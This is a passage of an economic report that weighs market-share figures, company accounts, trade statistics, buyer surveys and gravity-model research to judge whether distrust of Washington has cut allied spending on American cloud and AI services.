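On 25 June, even while Fable 5 was still off, 35 countries signed the AI statement at a Pax Silica summit in Washington, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports. Ten more countries signed the original declaration that day, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

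The signatures show that the order did not make Washington an unacceptable partner, but they are poor evidence of trust. Diplomats usually settle such texts weeks in advance, and governments give up almost nothing by signing. Governments that feared losing access also had more reason to sign, because Washington was talking that month about privileged access for "trusted partners". South Korea has been in Pax Silica since the start and still pays companies to build models that could replace American ones.

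Canada has been more hesitant to join Pax Silica. It attended the founding only as a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, and The National did not list it among the members in June. Five months later the Canadian government cut its subsidy for computing power rented from foreign companies' subsidiaries.

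## What market shares, company accounts and spending surveys show

Canada's subsidy and France's switch to Visio are single decisions, and most of the cases so far involve small sums. If allied buyers had turned away from American suppliers on a larger scale, local rivals should have gained market share. Such a change might appear in figures published by analysts, companies and statistical offices. Shares of the European cloud market are the best of these figures because they compare American and European sellers in the same place, so growth in the whole market does not distort the comparison.

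### European providers' share of their home market

European politicians mostly take their figures from Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Synergy, a market research firm, estimates what companies spend on rented computing power, platforms for building applications, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. European providers' share of that spending in Europe fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed near that level since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70%.

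The European firms' home revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61bn. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each have 2% of the market.

European providers' market share did not simply follow trust in the United States. They lost half their share in years that included the Schrems II judgment of 2020, and the decline stopped in 2022, when Pew found unusually high confidence in the United States. Their share then stayed flat while that confidence fell sharply. heise online's *European cloud market grows* reports that the sovereignty debate of 2025 did not appear to change market shares.

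Synergy published its figures in July 2025, only six months into Donald Trump's second term, so they cannot reflect the order on Anthropic's models or most of the purchases that followed Karim Khan's loss of his email. The European Commission was still relying on them in a draft text of June 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026).

European providers' flat share may also hide an effect of distrust, because it might have kept falling otherwise. It fell by about 2.8 points a year from 2017 to 2022. At that pace it would have been a little over 9% in 2024 instead of 15%, and the 5.6-point difference was worth about €3.4bn that year. This is a generous estimate of what European worries, and rules such as SecNumCloud, could have cost American firms in this market, because the decline would probably have slowed anyway once the customers who were easiest to win had left.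 John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, says European providers have mostly settled into serving local customers with specific local needs. Some of those needs must concern control over data, so distrust may help to explain why the share stopped falling at 15%.

The estimates also vary by about as much as the change an analyst would be looking for, so a two-point shift could be real or could come from a different way of counting. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* reports older Synergy figures in which European providers' share fell from 27% to 13% and the three American firms held 72%. Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share* gives Synergy's estimates for the second quarter of 2021 as "well under 16%" for European providers and 69% for the American firms. Bômont, who drew on several sources, puts the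 three American firms at 65% in 2024.

Synergy's figures leave out finished programs such as email and word processing, so its market shares would not reflect the switches to LibreOffice by Schleswig-Holstein and the Austrian army, or Germany's growing bill for Microsoft licences.

### The worldwide shares in 2026

Synergy's more recent worldwide estimate is that companies spent $168bn on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

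| Provider | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% | 103% |
| The three together | 62% | 61% | |

Amazon's market share fell three points in a year, while Google's rose three. The newcomers that took business from the leaders are mostly American too. SpaceX now has 3% of the world market, and Anthropic and the AI data-centre company CoreWeave have 2% each. Anthropic first entered Synergy's top ten in the quarter after Washington cut off the company's foreign customers. Amazon's loss is weak evidence of foreign distrust, because the business went mostly to other American companies.

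Websites might be a more sensitive indicator than corporate clouds because they cost little to move, as Servint learned after 2013. McCabe (2026), in *Europe's company websites are mostly served by US vendors*, identified the networks that deliver the main websites of 19,450 European companies. American vendors served 67.5% of these sites in Britain, 54% in the Netherlands, 44% in France, 31% in Germany and 19% in Poland.

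Poland is not the most anti-American of these countries, and it opposed the ownership clause in the EU's cloud certificate. McCabe's explanation, that Poland and Germany have large hosting industries of their own, seems right. His count covers only one date, so it can't show a trend. It also often identifies Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up and protects websites, when another company may store the site itself. Repeating the count every year might show a loss of trust before Synergy's figures did.

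### How large a loss would have to be

The Commission's sovereign cloud contracts are worth €180m over six years, or €30m a year, which is about 0.05% of a €61bn market. European providers would need about €610m more a year, roughly twenty times the €30m, to raise their share from 15% to 16%. They would need about forty times the €30m for a two-point gain, which might be large enough to distinguish from errors in the estimates. Some of the €30m may go to Google through S3NS.

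Synergy expected the European market to grow by about 24%, or €14.6bn, in 2025. That growth would average €40m a day, which is more than the Commission's contracts are worth in a year.

If widespread distrust cut the three American firms' growth in Europe from 24% to 22%, they would lose about €850m in the first year, based on combined sales of about €42.7bn in 2024. If European rivals won all of that business, the American share would fall by about 1.1 points, which is within the usual disagreement between estimates. If customers cancelled their projects instead, the whole market would shrink and the American share would fall by only about 0.35 points. A loss of that size would go unnoticed, even though it is 28 times the yearly value of the Commission's contracts.

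These figures can therefore rule out only large losses. If American firms had lost twenty percentage points of the foreign market, as in Daniel Castro's high estimate of 2013, the loss would be obvious today. A loss of one point would cost American companies over half a billion euros a year, but it would not show up in the figures for a year or more.

### American accounts

Company accounts are audited, which makes them more exact than market estimates, but the hyperscalers publish very little about Europe. Microsoft divides its revenue between the United States and all other countries. Amazon gives totals for Germany and Britain, where most of its sales are online shopping, and does not break down its cloud business by country. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports a single figure for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and most of that is advertising. If cloud sales in France stopped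 growing, outsiders could not tell from these accounts.

Fröhlich (2026) argues in *US-Infrastruktur boomt* that American companies selling storage equipment and servers could be under pressure in Europe without their worldwide results revealing it. In their latest quarters, revenue rose by 58% at Dell, 30% at NetApp and 38% at Everpure, formerly Pure Storage. None of them publishes enough detail to tell how storage is selling in Europe. Fröhlich may be right, but without those data he has no evidence that this has happened.

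IBM is a partial exception. Fröhlich reports that its German revenue fell by 5.5% in the second quarter of 2026, or 7.5% after adjusting for exchange rates, while its revenue across Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose by 4.1%. Germany is one of the allies where trust has fallen furthest, so this is what we would expect if distrust were reducing sales.

The drop in IBM's German sales is still weak evidence. The figure covers everything IBM sells, including consulting and mainframe computers, which large customers buy irregularly. One expiring contract or a year of cautious spending by German industry could cause the same drop. The evidence would be stronger if the drop lasted several quarters while IBM's rivals from other countries grew in Germany.

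### European accounts

The French company OVHcloud is the best European test case because it is large, sells mainly cloud services and has to publish its results. It should benefit from almost every worry described in this report. OVHcloud (2025) reported revenue of €1,084.6m for the year to August 2025, up 9.3%. Growth slowed to 7.2% the following year, the first to fall entirely within Trump's second term, according to Inside IT's *OVHcloud steigert Umsatz in Europa* (2026). Revenue that year rose by 6% in France, 6.8% in the rest of Europe and 10.7% outside Europe.

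A company that grows by 7% in a market growing by 24% loses about a seventh of its share in a year. The comparison is a little unfair to OVHcloud, which also sells web hosting and dedicated servers, both slower-growing businesses. Its public cloud, the product closest to Amazon's, grew by 20% in the last quarter of the year, still no faster than the market. Investors had not expected a sovereignty boom either. OVHcloud's shares fell by about 18% on one day in October 2025 after it gave a cautious forecast, according to *OVHcloud shares tumble as record revenue fails to offset soft growth guidance* (2025), published by Investing.com.

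One hint of a change comes from OVHcloud, whose sales in Europe outside France grew by 7.4% from March to May 2026, more than double the rate of the previous six months (TNW, 2026). For growth over the full year to August to reach 6.8%, sales there must have grown by about 12% between June and August, when Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign customers and then restored their access. Some customers may have been reacting to that.

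But OVHcloud had just reorganised its corporate sales force in six countries, and in August it announced steep price rises, which may have led customers to order early. Growth of 12% instead of 7% outside France is also worth only about €4m in one quarter.

OVHcloud may be losing business to other European providers as well as to American ones. StackIT won part of the Commission's tender and, according to Le Monde Informatique, a framework agreement with the Netherlands, whose government wants to depend less on non-European suppliers. That agreement brings in no revenue until public bodies order under it. StackIT began as the internal cloud of the private retail group that owns it, so a rise in its turnover might come partly from the group's own supermarkets.

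### Official trade statistics

Governments measure American exports of services, but in categories too broad to isolate sales of software and AI. The closest category is "digitally deliverable" services, those that can be supplied over the internet, which includes banking, consulting and patent licences as well as software. According to AmCham EU's *The Transatlantic Economy 2026* (2026), American exports of these services to Europe came to $361bn in 2024. AmCham EU put the 2023 figure at $320bn, or 49% of such American exports worldwide.

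AmCham EU's *Stormy Seas* (2026) estimates that services trade between the United States and the EU grew by 16% in 2025, with American exports of about $325bn. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Exports of services, ITAs* (2026) gives annual American exports of all services worldwide, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026) covers a recent month.

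| What the figure covers | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American digitally deliverable exports to Europe | $320bn (2023) | $361bn (2024) | +13% |
| Services trade between the US and the EU, both directions | $501bn (2024) | $581bn (2025, estimated) | +16% |
| American services exports to the world | $1,153bn (2024) | $1,232bn (2025) | +7% |
| The same, per month | $103bn (2025 average) | $110bn (July 2026) | +7% |

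Growth in American services exports slowed from 10% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. The total includes spending by foreign tourists and students in the United States, and Canadians in particular stayed away in 2025, so the slowdown does not necessarily show a broader reaction to that year's tariffs and quarrels. Services trade with Europe seems to have grown faster than total American services exports.

European statistics show much higher figures for the same trade. A report in Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, puts transatlantic services trade at a record €865bn, apparently for 2025, with an EU deficit of €178bn. At that year's average exchange rate, the total is roughly $980bn, against AmCham EU's $581bn, and the deficit is about $200bn, against the roughly $70bn that AmCham EU's figures imply. The totals differ by some $400bn a year, which is more than Asterès estimates European companies spend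 with American software and cloud firms. The mismatch that Pastoris and Schmitz found in intellectual-property payments probably explains part of the gap.

Most software sales to Europeans are also missing from these tables, because they go through Irish subsidiaries. American statisticians publish separate figures for services that foreign subsidiaries supply. Those figures would be more useful here, but they come out later.

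The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) says its most detailed statistics on services trade come out each July, so those for 2026 are due in July 2027. They may allow a better test of whether distrust affects American digital exports than any total would. Trust in the United States fell far more in Canada than in Japan, so if distrust matters, these exports should have grown more slowly to Canada than to Japan since 2024. An analyst would still have to allow for the trade war and the falling yen.

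### What buyers say they will do

Surveys point strongly in the other direction. Gartner (2025) surveyed 241 heads of IT in Western Europe between May and July 2025. Of these, 61% said geopolitics would increase their reliance on local or regional cloud providers, and 53% said it would restrict their future use of global ones.

Gartner conducted its survey during a dispute over tariffs, in the weeks after the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan had lost access to his email. Castro's 2013 forecast had relied too heavily on a survey taken at a similar moment. "Increase" could also mean a change of any size. A company that goes from spending nothing with Scaleway to spending €10,000 a year has increased its reliance on a local provider.

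If the 61% were typical buyers and each moved 5% of their cloud spending from American to European firms, European providers would gain about three points of market share. That share of Synergy's market was worth €1.9bn in 2024, and the gain would probably be visible. The survey answers are also compatible with each buyer moving only 1%, a gain of 0.6 points that would be too small to distinguish from error.

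A larger Gartner survey (2025) asked more than 2,500 technology executives around the world whether regional factors would change which suppliers they work with. Half of those outside the United States said yes, as did 31% of the Americans, who serve as a rough comparison group. American companies are not worried about Washington cutting them off, so only the 19-point difference could plausibly be about trust in the United States, and some of that may concern Chinese suppliers.

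Gartner (2026) also forecasts that European spending on sovereign clouds will rise from $6.9bn in 2025 to $12.6bn in 2026 and $23.1bn in 2027. It predicts that sovereign cloud projects will move 20% of current workloads from global to local providers, but that about 80% of the spending will come from new projects or from old systems that were never in the cloud. The remaining fifth would be about $2.5bn in Europe in 2026, or perhaps 3% of the 2025 cloud market.

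Gartner's forecast can be checked against Synergy's figures. Gartner expects European spending on sovereign clouds to grow by $10.5bn, or about €9.2bn, between 2026 and 2027. That is as much as all European cloud providers earned in their home market in 2024. If European providers win most of this new spending, their market share will rise well above 15%, unless they lose other customers. If their share stays flat, either the increase did not happen or American firms received much of it. Gartner's table shows North America spending more on sovereign clouds than Europe in 2026, so the term evidently covers services that American companies provide to their own government.

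Later forecasts are about plans rather than purchases. According to Maci (2026), in *Sovranità digitale*, Gartner predicted in November 2026 that over 90% of European organisations would have a digital sovereignty strategy by 2029, but considered complete technological autonomy out of reach. Gartner advises companies on such strategies and earns money when they decide they need one. Shepherd (2026), in *Dependencies that once delivered efficiency*, reports analysts' warnings that getting rid of foreign technology may not be feasible.

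### What sellers say about demand

European sellers report much steeper rises. T-Systems says demand for its sovereign cloud services has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, and Nextcloud says demand has risen fivefold since the start of Trump's second term, according to Le Monde Informatique. Both companies benefit if customers believe that others are already leaving American suppliers, and neither figure includes an amount in euros.

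T-Systems' parent, Deutsche Telekom, had 2% of the European cloud market in 2024, or about €1.2bn. If fourfold demand at T-Systems meant fourfold cloud revenue for the group, it would have gained about €3.7bn, equal to six points of that year's market. A gain that large would have been widely noticed, so "demand" must mean enquiries, or sales of a product that started small. Nextcloud is much smaller. If it had sold, hypothetically, €20m a year before 2025, a fivefold rise would add €80m, or 0.13% of the 2024 cloud market.

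Neither increase necessarily comes from distrust of Washington. The EU's digital resilience rules for banks (DORA) and its NIS2 law make companies examine their dependence on any outside provider. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which summarises a Reuters analysis, reports that cloud outages have also drawn attention to the risks of relying on a few providers. A bank that adds a second supplier because of an Amazon outage would do so even if Amazon were Dutch. The article also reports that purchasing criteria and contract awards are beginning to reflect concerns about control, which is better evidence than a seller's count of enquiries.

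### Where a lost sale can hide

Two things could explain why market shares don't match what buyers say. The switching costs described earlier may be keeping most buyers from acting on their worries. Or some buyers may be acting on them, but the money doesn't appear in the figures analysts use.

AI is the main reason to take the second possibility seriously. Synergy found that spending in Europe on AI-specific cloud services grew by 140 to 160% a year in 2025. Business Quarter's *European IT spending to reach $1.57tn* (2026) reports a Gartner forecast that Europeans will spend $167.7bn on data-centre systems in 2027, up from $129.2bn in 2026, partly because hardware prices are rising. A Dutch insurer that moves its archive from Amazon to a local provider, and then starts to process claims with Claude through Amazon, may pay Amazon more than before. Only the insurer and Amazon would then know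 that Amazon had lost the archive business.

Price rises can also hide lost sales in the totals. If Microsoft charges 9% more and sells 3% less, its revenue still grows by almost 6%. Exchange rates distort the totals too. IBM's growth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 4.1% in dollars but only 2.1% without currency movements, a difference as large as many plausible effects of distrust.

Contracts also delay the reaction. Suppose customers sign for three years and a third of the contracts come up for renewal each year. If 6% of customers leave when their contracts end, the provider loses 2% of its existing business in the first year, 4% by the end of the second and 6% by the end of the third. In a market growing by 24%, the first year's loss would reduce the provider's growth to about 21.5%. A company that signed a three-year contract in late 2024, just before Trump returned to office,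 could first leave in late 2027.

Market shares are unreliable because an analyst may count American products sold through European partners, such as S3NS and Delos, as European revenue. American suppliers also earn money from providers that everyone regards as European. OVHcloud, for example, offers private clouds that use VMware, which is American software, and has lost customers because of VMware's prices, according to TNW. A rise in European providers' share could therefore overstate American firms' losses, and the error will grow as sovereign clouds sell more.

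Amazon, Microsoft and Google could settle much of this by publishing their cloud revenue by country, but they have little reason to. A reported fall in Germany or France would encourage other customers to leave, and a rise would help politicians who argue that Europe is becoming more dependent every year.

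## Studies that estimate how distrust between countries changes trade

Trade economists have a standard way to estimate what customers would have bought if they had trusted the seller's country more, which cannot be learned from market shares or company accounts. They have used it mostly for goods and hardly at all for software, so their results are only the closest available evidence on software sales.

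### The gravity equation

In 1962 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen used an equation resembling Newton's law of gravity to explain how much countries trade. Trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them:

*X* = *G* × *Y*₁ × *Y*₂ ÷ *D*^*θ*

*X* is what country 1 exports to country 2, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are their national incomes, *D* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The exponent *θ* describes how quickly trade declines with distance. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to add other influences, such as trust:

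ln *X* = ln *G* + ln *Y*₁ + ln *Y*₂ − *θ* ln *D* + *β* × *trust* + other terms

The economist then finds the values of *θ* and *β* that best fit the data for many pairs of countries. If *β* is positive, countries buy more from those they trust than size and distance would predict. A change of Δ in trust multiplies trade by *e*^(*β*Δ). For example, Rose estimates *θ* at about 0.83 in *Trump and Trade*, which means that doubling the distance reduces trade by 44%. A common language raises trade by about 40%.

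Most recent studies replace the income terms with a separate constant for each exporter and each importer in every year. These constants absorb whatever affects all of a country's trade, such as a recession, an expensive currency, or a loss of trust that is the same everywhere. An equation of this kind can therefore show that Canada buys less from the United States than Japan does, after allowing for size and distance, but not that the whole world has started to buy less from it.

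### Trust between European peoples

*Cultural Biases in Economic Exchange?* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2008) gives the best-known estimate of the trust term. It uses Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion surveys. Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, these surveys asked about 1,000 people per country how much they trusted the people of other European countries, on a scale from 1 (no trust at all) to 4 (a lot of trust).

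Some nations are generally more trusting and some are generally more trusted, and these differences explain 64% of the variation in the answers. The rest is specific to each pair of countries. For example, the British trusted the French less than they trusted Italians or Spaniards, and the French trusted the British as little as they trusted Greeks. Guiso and colleagues connect this to the 198 years the two countries have spent at war since the year 1000.

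"Cultural Biases in Economic Exchange?" (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2009) finds that a country exports 10% more to a trading partner whose trust in it is one standard deviation higher. The difference is 39% for goods that vary in quality and about zero for standard commodities sold on an exchange. This fits the idea that trust matters where a contract cannot cover everything that might go wrong. Contracts for rented software have this limitation, so the effect of trust on software exports should be closer to 39% than to zero.

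Trade may also create trust, which would make these figures too high. The three economists therefore used only the part of trust that they could predict from shared religion and similar physical appearance, since trade cannot have caused either. The estimated effect rose from 10% to 63%. They doubted the higher figure because religion and ancestry probably affect trade in other ways too, so 10% is the safer estimate.

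The study's measure of trust is unusually close to the perceived risk, *π*, in the first section's inequality. In a separate survey of 1,990 people, those who reported more trust also thought it more likely that a stranger would return €1,000 received by mistake. But the trust question was about ordinary people, and a German company can trust Americans while fearing what their government might order Microsoft to do. The study also compares attitudes that took centuries to form, so it provides little evidence about how quickly trade would fall if trust collapsed in four years.

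### Approval of American leaders

Andrew Rose, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, used a measure that changes faster. Every year the polling company Gallup asks people in more than 100 countries whether they approve of the leadership of China, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. Rose added net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, to a gravity equation for those five exporters and 157 importers from 2006 to 2017. Exports were higher to countries where net approval of the exporter's leadership was higher, with a coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient was smaller but still clearly positive when he used BBC or Pew polls instead.

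Net approval of American leadership fell by 24 points between 2016, Barack Obama's last year in office, and 2017, Donald Trump's first. In a column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, Rose multiplied 0.24 by 0.91 to get 0.22 and reported a loss of 0.22% of American exports, or $3.3bn.

The calculation seems to contain a mistake. In a logarithmic equation, 0.22 means a fall of about 20%, or about $285bn. Rose's other summaries are also inconsistent. In his slides, he estimates that one point of approval is worth about 0.1% of exports, but in a brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank, he puts it at 0.01%. The coefficient implies about 0.9%.

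A 20% loss is not believable, because American goods exports grew by more than 6% in 2017 and would have had to grow by about a third without the loss. Net approval fell by more than 60 points in Canada and Mexico, which should have cut American sales there by about 40% relative to other markets. Exports to both countries instead grew at roughly the average rate.

The likely explanation is that Rose's equation has no separate constant for each pair of countries, so his coefficient reflects lasting friendships as well as changes in opinion. Countries that have long preferred German leaders to Russian ones also buy more from Germany, for many reasons that a new American president does not affect. Rose's work is good evidence that countries buy more from governments they like, but neither the $3.3bn nor the 20% is a usable estimate of what Trump's first year cost.

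### The quarrel over Iraq

A sudden quarrel between allies is a better test of how distrust affects trade, because it changes opinions without changing much else. In early 2003 France led the opposition at the United Nations to the American invasion of Iraq. The share of Americans with a favourable view of France fell from 83% in February 2002 to 35% in March 2003. That 48-point drop is about as large as the fall since 2022 in the share of Germans who call the United States a reliable partner.

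Michaels and Zhi (2010), in *Freedom fries*, estimate that the quarrel between the United States and France over the Iraq war reduced trade between the two countries by about 9%. In a 2008 draft, they measure how France's share of American trade with the euro area changed after 2002, product by product. Because the euro countries share a currency, exchange rates cannot explain a change in France's share. Tariffs hardly changed, and the French economy did about as well as its neighbours'.

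Trade in goods that companies buy as inputs fell by about 8%, nearly as much as trade overall. The draft's preferred explanation is that managers' own feelings influenced their decisions, though economists usually expect companies to buy the cheapest suitable part whatever they think of the country that makes it. In March 2003, two thirds of American graduates with household incomes above $75,000 had an unfavourable view of France. Companies behaved as if French inputs had become 1 to 6% more expensive, so a discount of that size would have been enough to keep the average customer.

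*Business as Usual?*, by Davis and Meunier, found that political tension had no significant effect on American imports, exports or foreign investment. Davis and Meunier counted hostile events in Reuters news reports and weighted them by seriousness, from 2.4 points for a formal complaint to 10 for a military attack. They then added the quarterly score to a gravity equation for American trade with 152 countries from 1990 to 2004. They also looked at France, whose score rose from an average of 35 to 124 in early 2003. American exports to France fell by about 5% during the quarrel over Iraq, but exports to Britain, which had joined the invasion, fell by about 11%. American imports of French wine, champagne, perfume and handbags held up.

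These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare different periods. Davis and Meunier treat the quarrel as over at the end of 2003, while Michaels and Zhi compare the years before it with 2003 to 2005. If American companies dropped French suppliers in 2003 and did not return to them in 2004, Davis and Meunier would count the reduced trade of 2004 as normal, and the quarrel would seem to have had little effect.

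Their estimates are also imprecise. In the version with a constant for each country, the effect on American exports to France is −8.5%, with a margin of error from about −20% to +5%. "No significant effect" here means that they could not rule out either zero or a 9% loss. The product-by-product comparison is the stronger design for this question, although it covers only one quarrel.

A boycott can also hurt companies outside the country it targets. *Study tracks U.S. boycott of French-sounding products during 2003 Iraq war* (Kelly 2015) reports University of Virginia research which found that American shoppers boycotted French-sounding brands. Many of these brands, such as Grey Poupon mustard, were American, so the boycott hurt companies whose sales do not appear in trade between the United States and France. Similarly, if a European customer leaves a local reseller of Microsoft products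 to avoid buying American, part of the loss falls on a European company.

### Tension in the news since 2015

Trade may have become more sensitive to politics since the Iraq war. In *Trade under Tensions* (2026), Chevalier, Crozet and colleagues collected reports by 164 press agencies from March 2015 to July 2025. For each pair among 201 countries, they calculated the share of reports mentioning both that had a negative tone. When that share rises, trade in goods between the two countries falls at once and stays lower for some time. Nonviolent events have about the same effect as violent ones, so the finding is relevant to quarrels between allies.

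The size of the effect is much less certain. A rise of one standard deviation in negative coverage reduces trade by as much as a tariff of between 0.06% and 8.19%, depending on the method and the period. Chevalier and colleagues find that the effect has been significantly stronger since the Covid pandemic. Their measure does not isolate trust, because negative coverage of two countries often reports tariffs and sanctions, which reduce their trade directly. Much of the coverage of the United States and Canada in 2025 must have been about such measures.

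Two recent studies are relevant to software. Fan and colleagues (2025) estimate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in political relations raises trade by 20% over ten years, so the full response to a quarrel may take much longer than the period most studies cover. Mulabdic and Yotov (2025) find that peaks in worldwide political risk reduce international trade as much as a 14% tariff would, and that services are among the products most affected.

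### Rules on data

Studies of data rules deal more directly with software, but they measure what governments require, not whom buyers trust. Ferracane and van der Marel (2018), in *Do Data Policy Restrictions Inhibit Trade in Services?*, scored the data rules of 64 countries from 2006 to 2016 on a scale from 0 (completely open) to 1 (virtually closed). According to their summary on VoxEU, France and Germany ranked just behind Russia, China and Turkey among the most restrictive countries in 2017.

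Ferracane and van der Marel compared service industries within each country, because countries with strict data rules differ from open ones in many other ways. They ranked 18 industries by how much software American companies in each use per worker, with telecoms and computer services near the top and construction near the bottom. If strict data rules reduce imports, countries that have them should import fewer data-heavy services than their other service imports would suggest.

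Ferracane and van der Marel found this effect for rules on moving data across borders, such as requirements to store it locally. Rules on how companies handle data inside the country, such as privacy paperwork, had little or no effect. University of Adelaide slides on the research give an average gain in services imports of 5%, apparently from lifting strict rules on cross-border data. In the version published in 2021, Ferracane and van der Marel describe the relationship more cautiously, as an association. Both have worked for ECIPE, the think tank that produced the high estimates of what the EU's cloud certificate would cost.

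Even if the 5% figure is right, it probably overstates what American companies lose. When a country requires data to be stored locally, Amazon can build a data centre there and keep its customers, even though cross-border trade falls.

The EU's adequacy decisions allow a test in the other direction, because they remove a barrier to data transfers. Without one, companies must draw up contractual clauses whenever they start a new kind of transfer, which is a particular burden for small firms. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 decisions up to 2020, including Safe Harbour and the Privacy Shield. The published version estimates that a decision raises digital trade with the EU by 7 to 9% compared with other trade. Digital trade here includes computer and telecoms equipment as well as services.

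The agreements with the United States account for much of this gain. If the Court of Justice struck down the current framework and the effect reversed, digital trade between the EU and the United States would fall by roughly 7%. The fall might be smaller, since many companies have contractual clauses ready. Some of the estimated gain may also come from friendlier relations, because the Commission considers the overall political relationship when choosing which countries to assess.

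### What carries over to software

An American importer in 2003 could replace a French valve with an Italian one at little cost. Office software is much harder to replace, so the response to a similar loss of trust should be smaller at first. Davis and Meunier likewise argue that, in trade generally, companies judge political risk when they invest and then largely ignore later quarrels because they have already spent the money.

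Switching costs also keep a customer from coming back. In the first section's invented example, the alternative costs €1m a year more than the American product, and moving to it costs €15m. We assume here that moving back would also cost €15m.

| Risk of a cut-off over five years | New customer | Existing American customer | Customer who has already left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | buys American | stays | does not return |
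| 5% | buys the alternative | stays | does not return |
| 12% | buys the alternative | leaves | does not return |

An existing customer leaves its American supplier only when the risk passes 10%, whereas a new customer chooses another supplier once the risk passes 2.5%. A customer that has left will not return even if the risk falls to zero, because switching back would cost €15m and save only €5m over five years. At a 1% risk, the American supplier would have to cut its yearly price from €10m to below €7.6m to win the customer back. Trade in French goods could recover within a few years of the Iraq quarrel, but a ministry that has moved its email may stay with its new supplier through several American presidencies.

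A European ministry may dislike the US government and also fear that it will cut off access to American software. American managers who avoided French suppliers in 2003 disliked France, but they did not expect the French government to disable the products they bought. The response in software could therefore be larger than 9% among buyers who can easily choose between suppliers, such as new companies or users of AI models.

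A 9% loss of European sales would be noticeable, costing the three largest American cloud companies nearly €4bn a year, or about six points of market share if European rivals won all of it. Synergy's 2025 figures show no such shift, but they came too early to settle the question. If Fan and colleagues are right that trade takes ten years to adjust fully to political relations, any change in sales in 2026 will mostly reflect the decisions of new customers, who are a small part of the market.
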